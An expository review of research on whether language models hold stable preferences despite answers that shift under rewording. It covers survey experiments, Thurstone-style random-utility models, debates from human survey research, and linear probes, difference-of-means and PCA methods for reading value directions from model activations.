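# Internal representations as evidence of stable values beneath variable language model outputs

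## Why the answers vary, and three ways to explain it

Large language models often give different answers to the same question about values when someone rewords it. A model may support a policy in one phrasing and oppose it in another, or switch sides when the answer options appear in reverse order. Researchers have found this instability in political questionnaires, cultural surveys and moral dilemmas. Some of them now examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, looking for a representation of a value or stance that stays constant while the answers change. They take such a representation as a sign of a real preference that the output expresses badly.

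*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives a clear example of this inference. It tested open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect) with requests in three framings: arguing a case, discussing a hypothetical and advising a person. On public policy questions, one of the models, Ministral, followed the user's stated lean almost perfectly. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, identified Ministral's own side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. A probe fitted on one framing also worked on the other two. The paper concludes that framing does not change the model's position, only the "output policy" that governs how the position affects the answer. The evidence supports that conclusion only if several separate claims hold, and knowing how a model produces an answer helps to identify them.

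### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers at any point in the computation, including those in the residual stream, are the model's activations.

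After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The software draws the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks that token.

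Answers can vary through sampling, when repeated runs of one prompt draw different answers from the same distribution. They can also vary through rewording, when a paraphrase, a new order of options or a new answer format leaves the question the same. Rewording changes the tokens the model receives, which changes its activations and the distribution of its answers. Before the answer begins, a fixed prompt produces the same activations on every run, however much the sampled answers vary. Constancy across repeated runs is therefore expected, but constancy across rewordings could be a discovery, because the activations as a whole do change.

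### How far rewording moves the answers

In a much-cited early demonstration, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, in ten near-identical phrasings. They set the temperature to zero, so sampling cannot explain the differences between answers. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Yet both models stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the test's chart under all ten phrasings, and the contradictions clustered on a subset of the propositions. These results also depended on prompts that pressed the models to choose an option. Without that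 pressure, the same version of GPT-3.5 chose a permitted option on only one of the 62 propositions.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found a similar fragility in answers about cultural values. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the order of the options (ascending or descending) and the reply format (a number or the option's text). On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In another test, the models rated cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

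Their most striking case concerns a 2025 report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries with a four-point scale that forced a choice. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking vanished. They concluded that such outputs are largely "constructed responses" to the way researchers ask. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the forced choice. It is weaker evidence that the model has no underlying preference, because a model that has learned to decline to rank lives would also choose the neutral option, and a forced choice might then reveal a preference that the neutral option hides.

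In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) measured the effects of sampling and rewording on political stance side by side, which none of the experiments above did. They rewrote 239 policy statements by grammatical rule, for instance from active to passive, or with the object in front ("It is the vaccination certificate that..."). Four open-weight models rated each version 30 times, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), at a temperature of 0.8. For Gemma-3-4B, the model whose ratings shifted most, two answers to an identical prompt typically differed by 0.24 to 0.42 points, answers to two versions with the same meaning by 0.63 to 1.23, and answers about two different policies by 2.10 to 2.31. Rewording therefore changed this model's ratings more than sampling did, but less than changing the policy did. If the answers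 depended on wording alone, one would expect little difference between policies. The models did worst on rewrites that reversed the meaning, sometimes failing to reverse their rating, so part of the instability probably comes from misunderstanding the sentence.

Huang and colleagues also looked for where the change occurs. They saved the activations from a run on the original statement and pasted them into a run on the rewritten one, at the last token of the prompt. Pasting in the full residual stream at the middle-to-late layers restored much of the original spread of ratings. This must work at the last layer, because the logits depend only on the residual stream there. But it also worked some layers earlier, which means that the effect of the rewording was present in the residual stream well before the model produced a number. One quantity within the residual stream might still have stayed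 the same, but only a direct measurement can show whether it did.

For cultural surveys, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, made a similar separation with twelve models and ten questions. For each model m and question q they computed a noise-to-signal ratio,

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where the first two terms are the standard deviations of the answers across random seeds and across system prompts, and the third is the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid pairs, or 42%. Because the spread between models is the denominator, the ratio can be high simply because the models agree with one another. It tells a researcher whether the survey can distinguish a model from its peers, which is a different matter from whether the model has a view. Counts of changed answers need the same care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed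 from its own reference answer about the justifiability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 prompt variants, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

Other studies found steadier answers. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 political issues and found the stance stable in 118 of 216 cases, even when the prompts supplied counterarguments, reversed the question or switched language. They used a temperature of 0.9, so the remaining instability partly reflects random sampling. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier model families gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, though ten pairs leave a wide margin of error. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports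 that smaller models sometimes changed their votes under paraphrase, that larger ones rarely did, and that the overall ideological pattern persisted. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), however, paraphrasing the Political Compass questionnaire moved the English economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points. No single rate of inconsistency describes language models in general, and an explanation of the unstable answers must also be compatible with the stable ones.

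### Three readings of the same answers

Suppose a researcher sets a model's temperature to zero and asks it in ten different wordings whether a wealth tax, a yearly tax on large fortunes, is a good idea. The model answers yes seven times and no three times.

On the noise reading, the model favours the tax and the three refusals are errors introduced by the wording, much as a respondent might tick the wrong box on a confusing form. The preference is latent, meaning that researchers don't observe it directly but infer it from many answers or from the model's internals. Statistical models of choice give this reading an exact form. Some behaviour fits it well. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to choose between tasks and then carry them out. They showed stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task, and these dispositions were more coherent in more capable models. Osman,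 Kutlu and colleagues (2026) use a more cautious version of the noise reading in *Whose Side Are You On?*. They ask for a model's stance on a politician's post in seven formats, discard the posts on which the answers conflict, and analyse the rest.

On the absence reading, the model has no attitude to the tax. Seven of the ten wordings happened to produce a yes, and another ten might produce only three. Khan and colleagues come close to this view. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) states it outright for one kind of case, saying that a model whose choice flips when the option labels change from a/b to x/y is "responding to surface form" and expresses no preference. A few flips are not enough to support that inference, because a weak preference plus error would also produce them. The inference is stronger when the answers follow the labels or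 the order of the options regardless of the content.

On the context-relative reading, the model has real preferences about the tax, but they vary with the setting. It might write as a policy analyst who approves when asked about "a tax on extreme wealth", and as a financial adviser who disapproves when asked about "a levy on family savings". Such a character is usually called a persona, whether it comes from the model's default training, a prompt or further training. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. Röttger and colleagues had already placed their models somewhere between a single stable persona and a mixture of many, with fixed opinions on some propositions and something closer to a random draw on others. A model may fit one reading on the wealth tax and another on capital punishment.

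The context-relative reading expects sensitivity to have a pattern, and some of it does. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then varied the description: they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or turned the strangers into "your family". For each variation v of a scenario x they measured the shift

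CPS = p(break the rule | v(x)) − p(break the rule | x),

and averaged each probability over three forms of the question, both orders of the actions and ten repetitions. Rewording and sampling should largely cancel in such an average. A directed effect remained. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the 132 people in a comparison survey moved the same way.

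This rules out the idea that all sensitivity is random error, but it does not yet establish that one model has several preferences. A person with one fixed set of values may treat a hostage who is a relative differently from one who is a stranger, because the two cases differ. The same caution applies to loaded questions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), contested terms and built-in political assumptions moved models towards the side they signalled, but adding a premise arguably changes the question. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) goes further and asks a model to explain why sweatshops are harmful and, separately, why they are beneficial. A model that argues both sides may be following instructions.

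A regular pattern in the answers is also not enough to show values because it can come from the order of the options. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt switches particular preferences on or off, and that a prompt that leads a model to favour the first-listed name tends to make it favour the first-listed city too. A preference for whatever comes first is hardly a value, so this regularity fits the absence reading at least as well as the context-relative one.

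### The argument in six premises

A seven-to-three tally doesn't show which reading is correct, which is why examining the model's internal state is appealing. If that state favours the wealth tax in all ten wordings, including the three where the model answers no, the noise reading seems best supported. Inferring a stable preference from that observation requires six premises, and the support for each reading depends on which premise fails.

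1. The activations contain a quantity that ranks options or stances, and researchers can read it. Usually they look for a direction, a line through the space of activations along which favourable shades into unfavourable, and they call the score for one input the readout. If no such quantity exists, the absence reading gains. It gains only a little if a search has merely failed to find one, since the preference might take a form that the method misses.

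2. The quantity is a valuation and not a description. A model can encode that left-wing parties favour a wealth tax, or that a passage speaks warmly of it, without favouring the tax. Knowledge of that kind would also survive rewording. If this premise fails, the stable readout stops counting against the absence reading, which predicts stable knowledge as readily as the other two do.

3. The model's choices depend on the quantity. A probe can pick up information that plays no part in the answer. If the readout favours the tax but has no influence on what the model says about it, something else produces the answers, and the absence reading again gains.

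4. The quantity stays put when rewording changes the answer. If the readout turns against the tax whenever the answer does, the picture of a fixed preference behind a faulty output loses its main support. Shifts that follow only labels and option order favour the absence reading, and shifts that follow the setting or persona a wording suggests favour the context-relative one. A defender of the noise reading can retreat to the claim that the error enters earlier, in the valuation itself, but then the internals no longer show a preference that is steadier than the answers.

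5. The quantity stays put across personas and conversations. Ten rewordings of one question may all leave the model in its default character. If the readout favours the tax there and opposes it when the model writes as a libertarian columnist, the context-relative reading gains, because the preference then belongs to the persona. One direction might encode better and worse in both characters (a stable scale) while the tax itself changes places on it, so that the model lacks stable ratings.

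6. A state with these features counts as the model's preference. Here the question is philosophical, and no further measurement of the same kind can settle it. Someone who thinks that a preference requires more, such as feeling or a role in long-term plans, can accept the first five premises and still deny that the model prefers anything. The absence reading would then be right that there is no preference and wrong that the wording makes up the answers.

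## A fixed preference plus error: the statistical model

The noise reading had an exact mathematical form long before language models existed. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone described how people compare two things at a time, such as the weights of two objects or the extremity of two statements about capital punishment. He assumed that the same thing makes a slightly different impression on each occasion. Applied to preferences, this means that each option has a utility, a number for how much the chooser favours it, and that the utility fluctuates around a fixed mean. If option x has mean μx and variance σx², and the fluctuations are normal and independent, then

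P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The means represent the latent preference and the variances represent the error. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies this model to forced choices between educational ideas, and other researchers have fitted such utilities to language models' choices over hundreds of outcomes, treating the leftover inconsistency as random, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* recounts.

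Suppose x is a wealth tax, y is no wealth tax, the means differ by 0.5 and both variances are 1. The difference between the two utilities then has a standard deviation of √2, and the model chooses the tax with probability Φ(0.5/√2), or 64%. Its answers to two independent wordings match 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. But if the model answers 100 wordings, there is about a 99.7% chance that it chooses the tax in most of them. A model can therefore give different answers to nearly half of all pairs of wordings and still have a preference that a large enough sample recovers.

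Ten wordings are too small a sample. With these numbers, the tax wins a majority of ten only 73% of the time, and a fair coin splits seven to three or wider in 34% of sets of ten flips. A seven-to-three tally therefore fits a weak preference about as well as it fits a fair coin.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random errors but not the fixed effects of a design. If all 100 prompts list the tax first and the model favours whichever option comes first, the majority answer will be very stable but may be wrong.

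### What an average hides

Suppose instead that half of the 100 wordings read like a policy seminar and half like a personal finance column. The model supports the tax in 88% of the seminar wordings and 40% of the finance wordings. Its average is again 64%, and two wordings drawn at random again agree 54% of the time. Neither figure shows that the model leans against the tax in the finance wordings. In Thurstone's units, its mean utility difference is about 1.66 for the seminar wordings and −0.36 for the finance wordings.

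To tell this model from one with a fixed 64% tendency, a researcher has to sort the wordings by kind and compare variances. Score yes as 1 and no as 0, and let p_k be the share of yes answers in kind k. With equal numbers of each kind,

variance of the answers = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k.

The average measures the scatter among wordings of the same kind, and the last term measures the difference between kinds. In the example, 0.230 = 0.173 + 0.058 after rounding, so a quarter of the variance comes from the difference between kinds. For the model with one fixed tendency, the last term would be zero apart from sampling error. Fifty wordings of each kind are enough to detect the difference, because the two shares are 48 percentage points apart and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 20. But the researcher must choose the kinds before seeing the answers, because it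 is always possible to sort known answers into groups that differ.

*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance of correct answers on benchmarks in this way, with separate terms for item difficulty, prompt version and repeated run. Nguyen and Ahmad's cultural survey could support a similar analysis. Their 30 prompt variants combined three tones with ten persona wordings, but they computed one standard deviation over all 30, which mixes differences between tones with scatter among wordings within a tone.

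Comparisons among three options can reveal a mixture of orderings even when nobody knows how to sort the wordings. If a model chooses tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over water 80% of the time, a single ordering with equal noise on every option implies that it chooses tea over water at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, and found significant violations for every model and dataset. The violations remained when the prompt and option order were fixed. The paper concludes that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices.

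The result is weaker evidence against Thurstone's full formula, which lets some options be noisier than others. Take three options with means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. The formula gives 57% for the first over the second, 88% for the second over the third, and 63% for the first over the third. The rule fails even though the means are fixed. A defender of a single preference can appeal to unequal noise, but then has to explain why the model's responses to some options are so much noisier.

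A large difference between kinds of wording does not by itself establish the context-relative reading either, since a habit such as choosing the first option can also produce that difference. The interpretation depends on how the kinds of wording differ. Political scientists long argued over a similar problem in human surveys.

### The same dispute about people

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice in a row, where chance alone would produce ten. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, people's third answers could be predicted as well from their first answers as from their second. Converse inferred that a minority had firm opinions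 and that everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. He called the coin-toss answers "non-attitudes", and so held the absence reading for most respondents.

The pattern Converse relied on has another explanation. If people have fixed attitudes and make an independent error in each interview, the errors do not accumulate, so the first answers predict the third as well as they predict the second. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, built a model of this type and applied it to the earlier findings. He attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories rather than to the respondents. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe the disagreement as being over whether the vagueness lay in people's minds, as Converse held, or in the questions, as Achen held.

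Zaller and Feldman (1992) found neither account satisfactory. By most estimates, measurement error made up half or more of the variance in answers to a typical attitude question, and nobody had explained what it consisted of. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, they proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. When an interviewer asks a question, people average whichever considerations come to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind more easily. For example, one teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

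Their evidence came from a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Respondents talked about the issues as well as choosing answers. When interviewers asked them to stop and think before choosing, about three quarters voiced some conflict or ambivalence. Those who voiced more conflict also tended to give less stable answers. Among people who explained their answers about government job guarantees afterwards, 91% of those whose remarks all pointed one way gave the same answer both times, compared with half of those whose remarks were evenly balanced, though there were only seven in that group. Conflict within a single interview predicted almost nothing, so the measure had to cover both interviews. Like the teacher, people often seemed unaware of the other side of their own opinion.

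In Zaller and Feldman's model, a person's average answer can be stable even if she has no stored attitude to the question. If 80% of her relevant considerations favour the liberal side and she answers each time from one drawn at random, she will give the same answer in two interviews only 68% of the time, but over many interviews about 80% of her answers will be liberal. Zaller and Feldman observed that researchers had repeatedly found this pattern of large fluctuations around a stable centre and had interpreted it as a true attitude plus error. If rewording changes which considerations a language model draws on, a stable average over many wordings would likewise be consistent with either a fixed preference plus error or no stored preference.

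Researchers still disagree about why people's survey answers change. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between, and on average 23% changed their answer. A respondent who chooses one option with probability p will change with probability 2p(1 − p), so a rate of 23% corresponds to someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time. Placing an identical question before both copies, to bring the same considerations to mind each time, made almost no difference. This is evidence against shifting considerations as the main cause, at least in surveys of this design. In another experiment, Jenke and King told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. About 45% did not choose A every time. Jenke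 and King concluded that people's choices are partly random even when their beliefs stay fixed.

### Separating a moral stance from the form of the answer

A person who is asked the same question twice may remember it. A language model starts each new conversation from the same state, so researchers can repeat a question as often as they like and vary one feature at a time. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used this to separate the influences on the answers of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Answering "yes" to a question endorses the proposition, uses a particular word and may also select the option printed first. When a model's answer changes between "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", any of these could be responsible.

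Huang used twenty established dilemmas, nearly all with their original text. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good, and the other follows the rule. He then crossed the form of the question with the printed order and the answer labels. For two forms that differ in one feature, let p₊ be the probability of choosing the greater-good course when the feature favours it, and p₋ the probability when the feature works against it. Then

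z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The feature's pull cancels out in the sum z, so z estimates the model's stance. The difference b estimates the pull. With the earlier figures of 88% and 40%, z is 0.28 and b is 0.48. The arithmetic is the same as in the wealth tax example, but here the difference counts as bias because "yes" to one question and "no" to its reverse express the same judgment.

Across 1.35 million trials, every model configuration showed at least one effect of this kind distinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall yes/no effect, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08, and would have passed an ordinary check with reversed questions. But when Huang replaced yes and no with the neutral labels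 A and B, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards an affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it.

Huang found a fairly steady stance beneath these effects. He had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales instead of answering yes or no, and varied the scale, its direction and the wording. For each configuration, the estimates typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms. He also let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it as favouring one course or the other. These decisions agreed closely with the ratings (median correlation 0.87 across configurations).

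Huang summarised the forced choices with a relative of Thurstone's model,

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the stance from the ratings, s sets how gradually the choice probability changes with the stance, and m is a shift caused by the form of the question. Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is exactly torn, the two forms produce 82% and 18% support for the greater-good course. Where θ is 0.9, they produce 99.8% and 95%. A model that is easily swayed can therefore look consistent if the test contains only questions on which it leans heavily one way.

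For these dilemmas, the results are strong evidence against the idea that wording alone produces the answers. They support a modified noise reading, in which much of the error is systematic and researchers have to design their experiments to balance it out. They provide much less evidence about the context-relative reading, because Huang kept the stories fixed and used no personas. Huang also acknowledges that the models may have been trained on these well-known dilemmas, and a memorised verdict would also stay the same when the answer format changed.

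### Does a stable centre show a value core?

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that each model has a "value core" around which its answers swing. They put 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to 106 models in 625 contexts, about 150,000 queries per model. The contexts combined five levels each of economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. For each model and context, they scored the answers on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence, by multiplying the probability of each answer by its score and adding up the items. They then compared the centre and spread of each model's scores with those of about 95,000 human respondents. The models' answers fluctuated, but each model's scores clustered around a centre, usually some way from the human average.

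Any set of answers has a centre, even if no preference produced it. Suppose a simulated respondent gives every answer to every item the same probability, whatever the context. Its score will be identical in all 625 contexts, so it will have a perfectly stable centre and no spread. If it instead picks one answer at random for each item, averaging around 24 items for each value will still reduce the spread to about a fifth of that of a single answer. Such a respondent would probably also score some distance from the human average, because people do not choose the middle of every scale. The main text compares the models with people, but not with a respondent like this.

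The comparison of spreads has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report that 11 of 21 representative models vary less than the least varied human national group. But the human figure measures differences between people, while the model figure measures how much a single model varies across contexts. One person who answered the survey 625 times would presumably also vary less than a country does. The paper's figures also make it hard to treat a small spread as evidence of a well-formed core. It describes the closed models as fully crystallised, with an average spread of 0.159, and the open models as less so, although their average is lower, at 0.110.

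Some of the evidence shows more than the existence of a centre. The models' centres differ, which evenly random answering could not explain, though fixed habits such as favouring high numbers might. A better test would estimate each model's centre from half of the items and use it to predict the model's answers to the other half, including items worded so that agreeing indicates the opposite preference.

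Resistance to pressure would also be informative, but the results on it are mixed. A targeted prompt raised the power score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.44 to 0.85, while attempts to raise its tradition score by prompting had little effect. Context also changed the answers in regular ways. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy affected six. Zhang and colleagues say the fluctuation is not random noise. An average over 625 contexts may therefore hide differences between settings, just as the 64% average did for the wealth tax.

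### Where the randomness enters

More careful experiments on outputs can remove many sources of error, but some rival explanations predict the same answers. In an example from Jenke and King, someone thinks option x has probability π of being the better one. On a random utility account, a chance error shifts this estimate just before each choice, and the person picks x if the result is above one half. On a probability matching account, the estimate stays fixed, and the person picks x in a fraction π of cases. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, both accounts predict that the person picks x with probability π. Jenke and King say that, for preferences in general, lasting dispositions and judgments formed on the spot are "observationally equivalent".

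The difference matters for the noise reading because the utilities themselves fluctuate in Thurstone's model. A language model's answers could therefore fit his formula perfectly even if the model lacked the constant valuation that the fourth premise requires. A tally of answers cannot show whether the error arises in the valuation or between the valuation and the answer. Activations recorded for each wording might show this, because a readout from them can stay the same when the answer flips, or even favour the option the model didn't choose.

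## How a value is read from activations

Most readouts of this kind come from a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A researcher fits these weights to data, and they are not part of the model. The meaning of the score therefore depends on the data and on how strictly the researcher tests the fit.

### Training a linear probe

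Suppose a researcher wants to score how favourable a model is to various policies. She collects several hundred policies and labels each one from the model's behaviour, for instance by whether it supports the policy in a forced choice. The prompts used to produce the activations matter as much as the labels. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tried to predict how fine-tuning a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, across 66 values. The best methods that used activations from a model applying the values in context reached a correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, compared with 0.05 for methods that used written descriptions of the values.

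She then runs each prompt through the model and saves the activations at one token and one layer. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because only it can carry information from the whole prompt. *Advising or Convincing?* recorded activations at every layer for two positions, the end of the stance in the prompt and the start of the response. Each item now has a vector h, which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B.

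The next step is to fit

readout = w·h + b,

where w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. If the labels y are numbers, ridge regression chooses the w and b that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term measures the errors, and the second penalises large weights. For yes-or-no labels, logistic regression converts the readout into a probability, again usually with a penalty. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights could reproduce almost any set of 500 labels exactly, including random ones.

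A good fit to the training items therefore shows very little, and the researcher has to score items that the probe has not seen. She also has to keep all prompts about a question on the same side of the split, as *Advising or Convincing?* did. If one wording of the wealth tax question is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe may succeed just by recognising the tax. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 tasks to fit a probe, 1,000 to set the penalty and 1,000 to test it. The researcher also needs separate data to choose the layer, because the layer that scores best out of 40 on the test items will look slightly too good by luck.

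The readout rises when the activations move in the direction defined by the weights w, and stays the same when they move at right angles to it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the activations can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the readout. So a value could stay constant across rewordings even though the activations as a whole change.

### Two other ways to find a direction

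A simpler method is to average the activations for favourable items, average those for unfavourable items, and subtract:

v = mean(h, favourable) − mean(h, unfavourable).

This difference of class means often points in a different direction from the probe's weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that the difference of means gives the direction in which activations move when a concept changes, while a probe gives the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first equal to stance plus formality and the second equal to formality alone. When only the stance changes, only the first number moves, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). A probe can isolate stance by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees away. The two directions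 would coincide if the unwanted variation were uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes this condition when it describes the difference of means as a special case of a standard classifier.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers often apply it to the differences between paired favourable and unfavourable prompts. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that first flips the sign of each difference at random. PCA usually starts by subtracting the average, which would remove the shift that all the pairs share if the signs were not flipped. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher still has to decide which end is favourable. A regression probe is the natural choice for predicting utilities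 because, unlike this form of PCA or the difference of means, it can use graded labels.

Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In d dimensions, the cosines of random pairs average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is thus more than six standard deviations from zero and would almost never occur by chance. But the two directions are still 84 degrees apart, so a cosine far above chance does not show that two directions are nearly the same.

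The three methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction separating positive from negative adjectives in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The probe's direction and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.99, and the PCA direction had a cosine of 0.90 with the probe's direction and 0.95 with the difference of means. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found much less agreement in two larger models. For five traits, including formality and truthfulness, the cosines between the difference of means and the first principal component ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The negative signs may mean little because a principal component's sign is arbitrary, but none of the values is close to 1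 in size. Tigges and colleagues used a fixed sentence template in which little besides sentiment varied, so sentiment was probably the largest source of variation. With less uniform prompts, the largest component may follow topic or length instead. PCA's failure to find a value is therefore weak evidence that the value is absent.

### Utilities in choices and in activations

Several later studies of model preferences start from a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They asked 18 open-weight and five proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they presented the outcomes in both orders. There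 are 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on pairs whose utilities seemed close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the choices.

The larger models made more decisive choices, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. If each choice were random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, but in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. As models grew, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. The largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The method also produced the disputed ranking of lives by nationality that disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral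 option.

The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities, which place a model's options in a single ranking, predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

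Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a ranking inside the open-weight models by giving them one outcome at a time and recording the activations. They trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance, then checked how well the predictions matched the models' choices. Accuracy was higher in larger models and at deeper layers. In the largest models, it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices. Each input contained only one outcome and no A or B label, so the probe's score could not depend on an option's position or label.

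This evidence is stronger if the outcomes in the test choices were new to the probe, but Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether they were. If the probe was trained on the same outcomes in other pairs, it could predict the test choices without finding any general representation of utility. There were only 500 outcomes, and a probe on a large model has thousands of weights, so it could in principle learn a separate score for each outcome. Wider activations would make this easier, so the improvement with scale does not rule it out. The main comparison between models also used the layer with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the results a little. Gilg and colleagues give firmer support for the first premise, because their probe predicts utilities for new tasks, including tasks on topics left out of its training.

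The appendices of *Utility Engineering* describe five tests of rewording in addition to swapping the options. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages. They altered capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and spelling, asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?", and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue. They also placed the question after long extracts from software engineering tasks. After each change they fitted the utilities again and found them highly correlated with those from the other versions.

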